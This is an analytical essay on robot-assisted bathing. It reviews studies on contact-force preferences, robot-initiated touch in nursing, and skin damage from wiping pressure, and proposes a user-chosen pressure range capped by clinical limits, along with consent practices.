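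Under a strict ranking of body parts, 1 N of excess force on the top-ranked part takes precedence over 20 N of excess on the lowest. PrioriTouch reduces this problem by learning a ranking that depends on the current forces. It fills the ranking one place at a time, taking into account the parts already placed. When the person complains about a body part, the program learns to rank that part higher in similar situations. An older whole-arm controller exceeded the force limits about three times as often as PrioriTouch.

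In the trial with eight people, participants rated comfort near the top of the scale but rated the robot's removal of ground coffee at only 3.06 out of 5. Ranking contacts did not cause the poor cleaning, since the method they liked less scored even lower, at 2.53. The ratings still show that a robot can respect people's contact preferences without washing them well.

### The same touch with a different purpose

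Preferences about place and force do not cover why the robot is touching someone. Chen, King and colleagues (2013) tested the role of this reason in *An Investigation of Responses to Robot-Initiated Touch in a Nursing Context*, with 56 students aged 18 to 29. Each lay in a hospital bed while a robot lowered a towel-covered hand onto their forearm, moved it 14 cm along the arm and back, and withdrew. The average force was 2.44 N and varied little between people.

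The two groups differed only in what the robot said. It told 28 students that it was cleaning their arm, and the other 28 that everything would be all right and they were doing well. Ten students in the comforting group would have preferred the robot not to touch them, compared with one in the cleaning group. On a seven-point scale, students rated the cleaning touch as slightly necessary (4.8) and the comforting touch as slightly unnecessary (2.9).

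A cost that measures only force gives both groups the same score. A designer fitting a force penalty to these answers would have to treat 2.44 N as unwelcome for one group and acceptable for the other. Lowering the threshold would probably not have helped, since several students already found the touch surprisingly light. The system must represent purpose separately from force, for instance with a rule that the robot may touch a body part only for a task the person has agreed to.

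Explaining the purpose of a touch takes more than adding a spoken announcement. Half the students in each group heard the robot's words before the touch and half afterwards. Those who were warned were more aroused and more inclined to prefer no touch, contrary to what Chen and colleagues expected. The voice may have startled them. Explanations could also be abused. The cleaning was only simulated, so a robot that says it is cleaning may get people to accept contact they do not need.

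The 56 participants were young, mostly engineering students, and all of them let the robot touch them a second time. Someone who depends on a robot for every wash might care either less or much more about its stated purpose than they did.

### Whose standard should set the target

The reason to copy caregivers is that they know about dangers the care recipient may not feel. The therapists in Liang and colleagues' recordings took two precautions that few care recipients would think to ask for: they aligned a person's trunk before a roll so that no limb became trapped, and they kept the time in a hoist short to avoid dizziness and discomfort.

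Caregivers also choose methods that spare their own backs. To place a bedpan under the heavy manikin, therapists rolled it onto its side, which takes less effort than lifting the hips. A strong robot does not need to save effort, so this reason for rolling would not apply to a robot that copied them. Some methods serve both people. Rolling someone slowly, one body segment at a time, helps a small caregiver and also suits a care recipient prone to dizziness. Researchers cannot tell from recorded forces alone whether the caregiver chose the method for their own sake or the recipient's.

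Surveys of care recipients are useful because only the person being touched can say what distresses them. But people judge a wash partly by how clean it makes them feel. Konya and colleagues cite studies in which some patients felt cleaner after a wash with soap and a cotton towel, although in the team's own tests disposable towels removed oily dirt at a lower pressure. Someone who associates scrubbing with cleanliness may ask for more force than their skin can tolerate. PrioriTouch accepts requests for more force as well as less, so such a request could raise the force limit.

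The designer seems to need both sources to set the target, because measurements of caregivers are better evidence of what a task requires and care recipients' answers are better evidence of what is acceptable. The designer also needs measurements of the skin to account for damage that neither group can feel or see.

### A preferred range under a clinical ceiling

One way to combine the sources is to let the person choose a range of pressure, but only between a floor that the task sets and a ceiling that clinical evidence sets. *Assistax* already rewards force inside a preference band, though without a clinical ceiling. If the floor is L, the ceiling is C and the person prefers pressures from a to b, the robot aims for

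max(L, a) ≤ pressure ≤ min(b, C)

The table uses a floor of 5 mmHg and a ceiling of 20 mmHg for washing a forearm.

| Preferred range | Range the robot uses |
|---|---|
| 8–15 mmHg | 8–15 mmHg |
| 15–30 mmHg | 15–20 mmHg |
| 25–35 mmHg | None, because the preference is above the ceiling |
| 0–3 mmHg | None, because the preference is below the floor |

The last two rows require a judgment that can't be calculated. If someone's skin is too sore for 5 mmHg, the robot could soak the dirt first or leave the wash to a caregiver. If someone wants a hard scrub, the robot could offer 20 mmHg and explain why it will not press harder. But a clear-headed adult may reasonably reply that the only damage at 25 mmHg is extra water loss, which they would accept to feel clean. Overruling them on that evidence seems hard to justify. Enforcing a limit that prevents torn skin would be easier to justify, but nobody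 has measured that limit.

The pressure ceiling also varies between people. Konya (2024), in *Effectiveness of weak wiping pressure during bed baths*, wiped the forearms of 149 older patients at 20–30 mmHg, and 26.2% developed a damaged skin barrier. Kidney disease, purpura, dry skin, dependence in daily activities and body mass index helped predict which patients did. A 20 mmHg ceiling is therefore stricter than most of these patients needed for a single wash, but this has little downside if lower pressure still cleans the skin.

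Both the preferences and the ceiling change over time. PrioriTouch warns that posture, clothing and fatigue alter what people find comfortable, and that survey answers can differ from how the contact feels. Skin had not recovered a day after ordinary wiping, so a firm wash one day may be a reason to lower the ceiling the next. The robot would need to keep a record of recent washes, including those by human caregivers, and check the skin each time it washes someone.

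The students in Chen and colleagues' experiment signed a consent form and heard about the risk of undesirable contact, but did not know that the robot would deliberately touch them. That may be acceptable in a short experiment about surprise, but not in daily care. Someone who agrees to have their arm washed has not necessarily agreed to have their groin washed, and someone who agreed yesterday may refuse today. The robot should probably ask before touching each new body area and wait for an answer, rather than just announce what it is about to do.

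The evidence also leaves out people who cannot answer questions. The hospital trial included only patients who could communicate, and Shishido and Yano excluded people with dementia or delirium. A relative or regular caregiver may know that someone hates having their face washed, but is less likely to know what pressure feels right on their shin. A designer could have the robot start at the low end of the cleaning range, use a few light wipes, and stop if the person pulls away, although this default would still be based on measurements from patients who could communicate.
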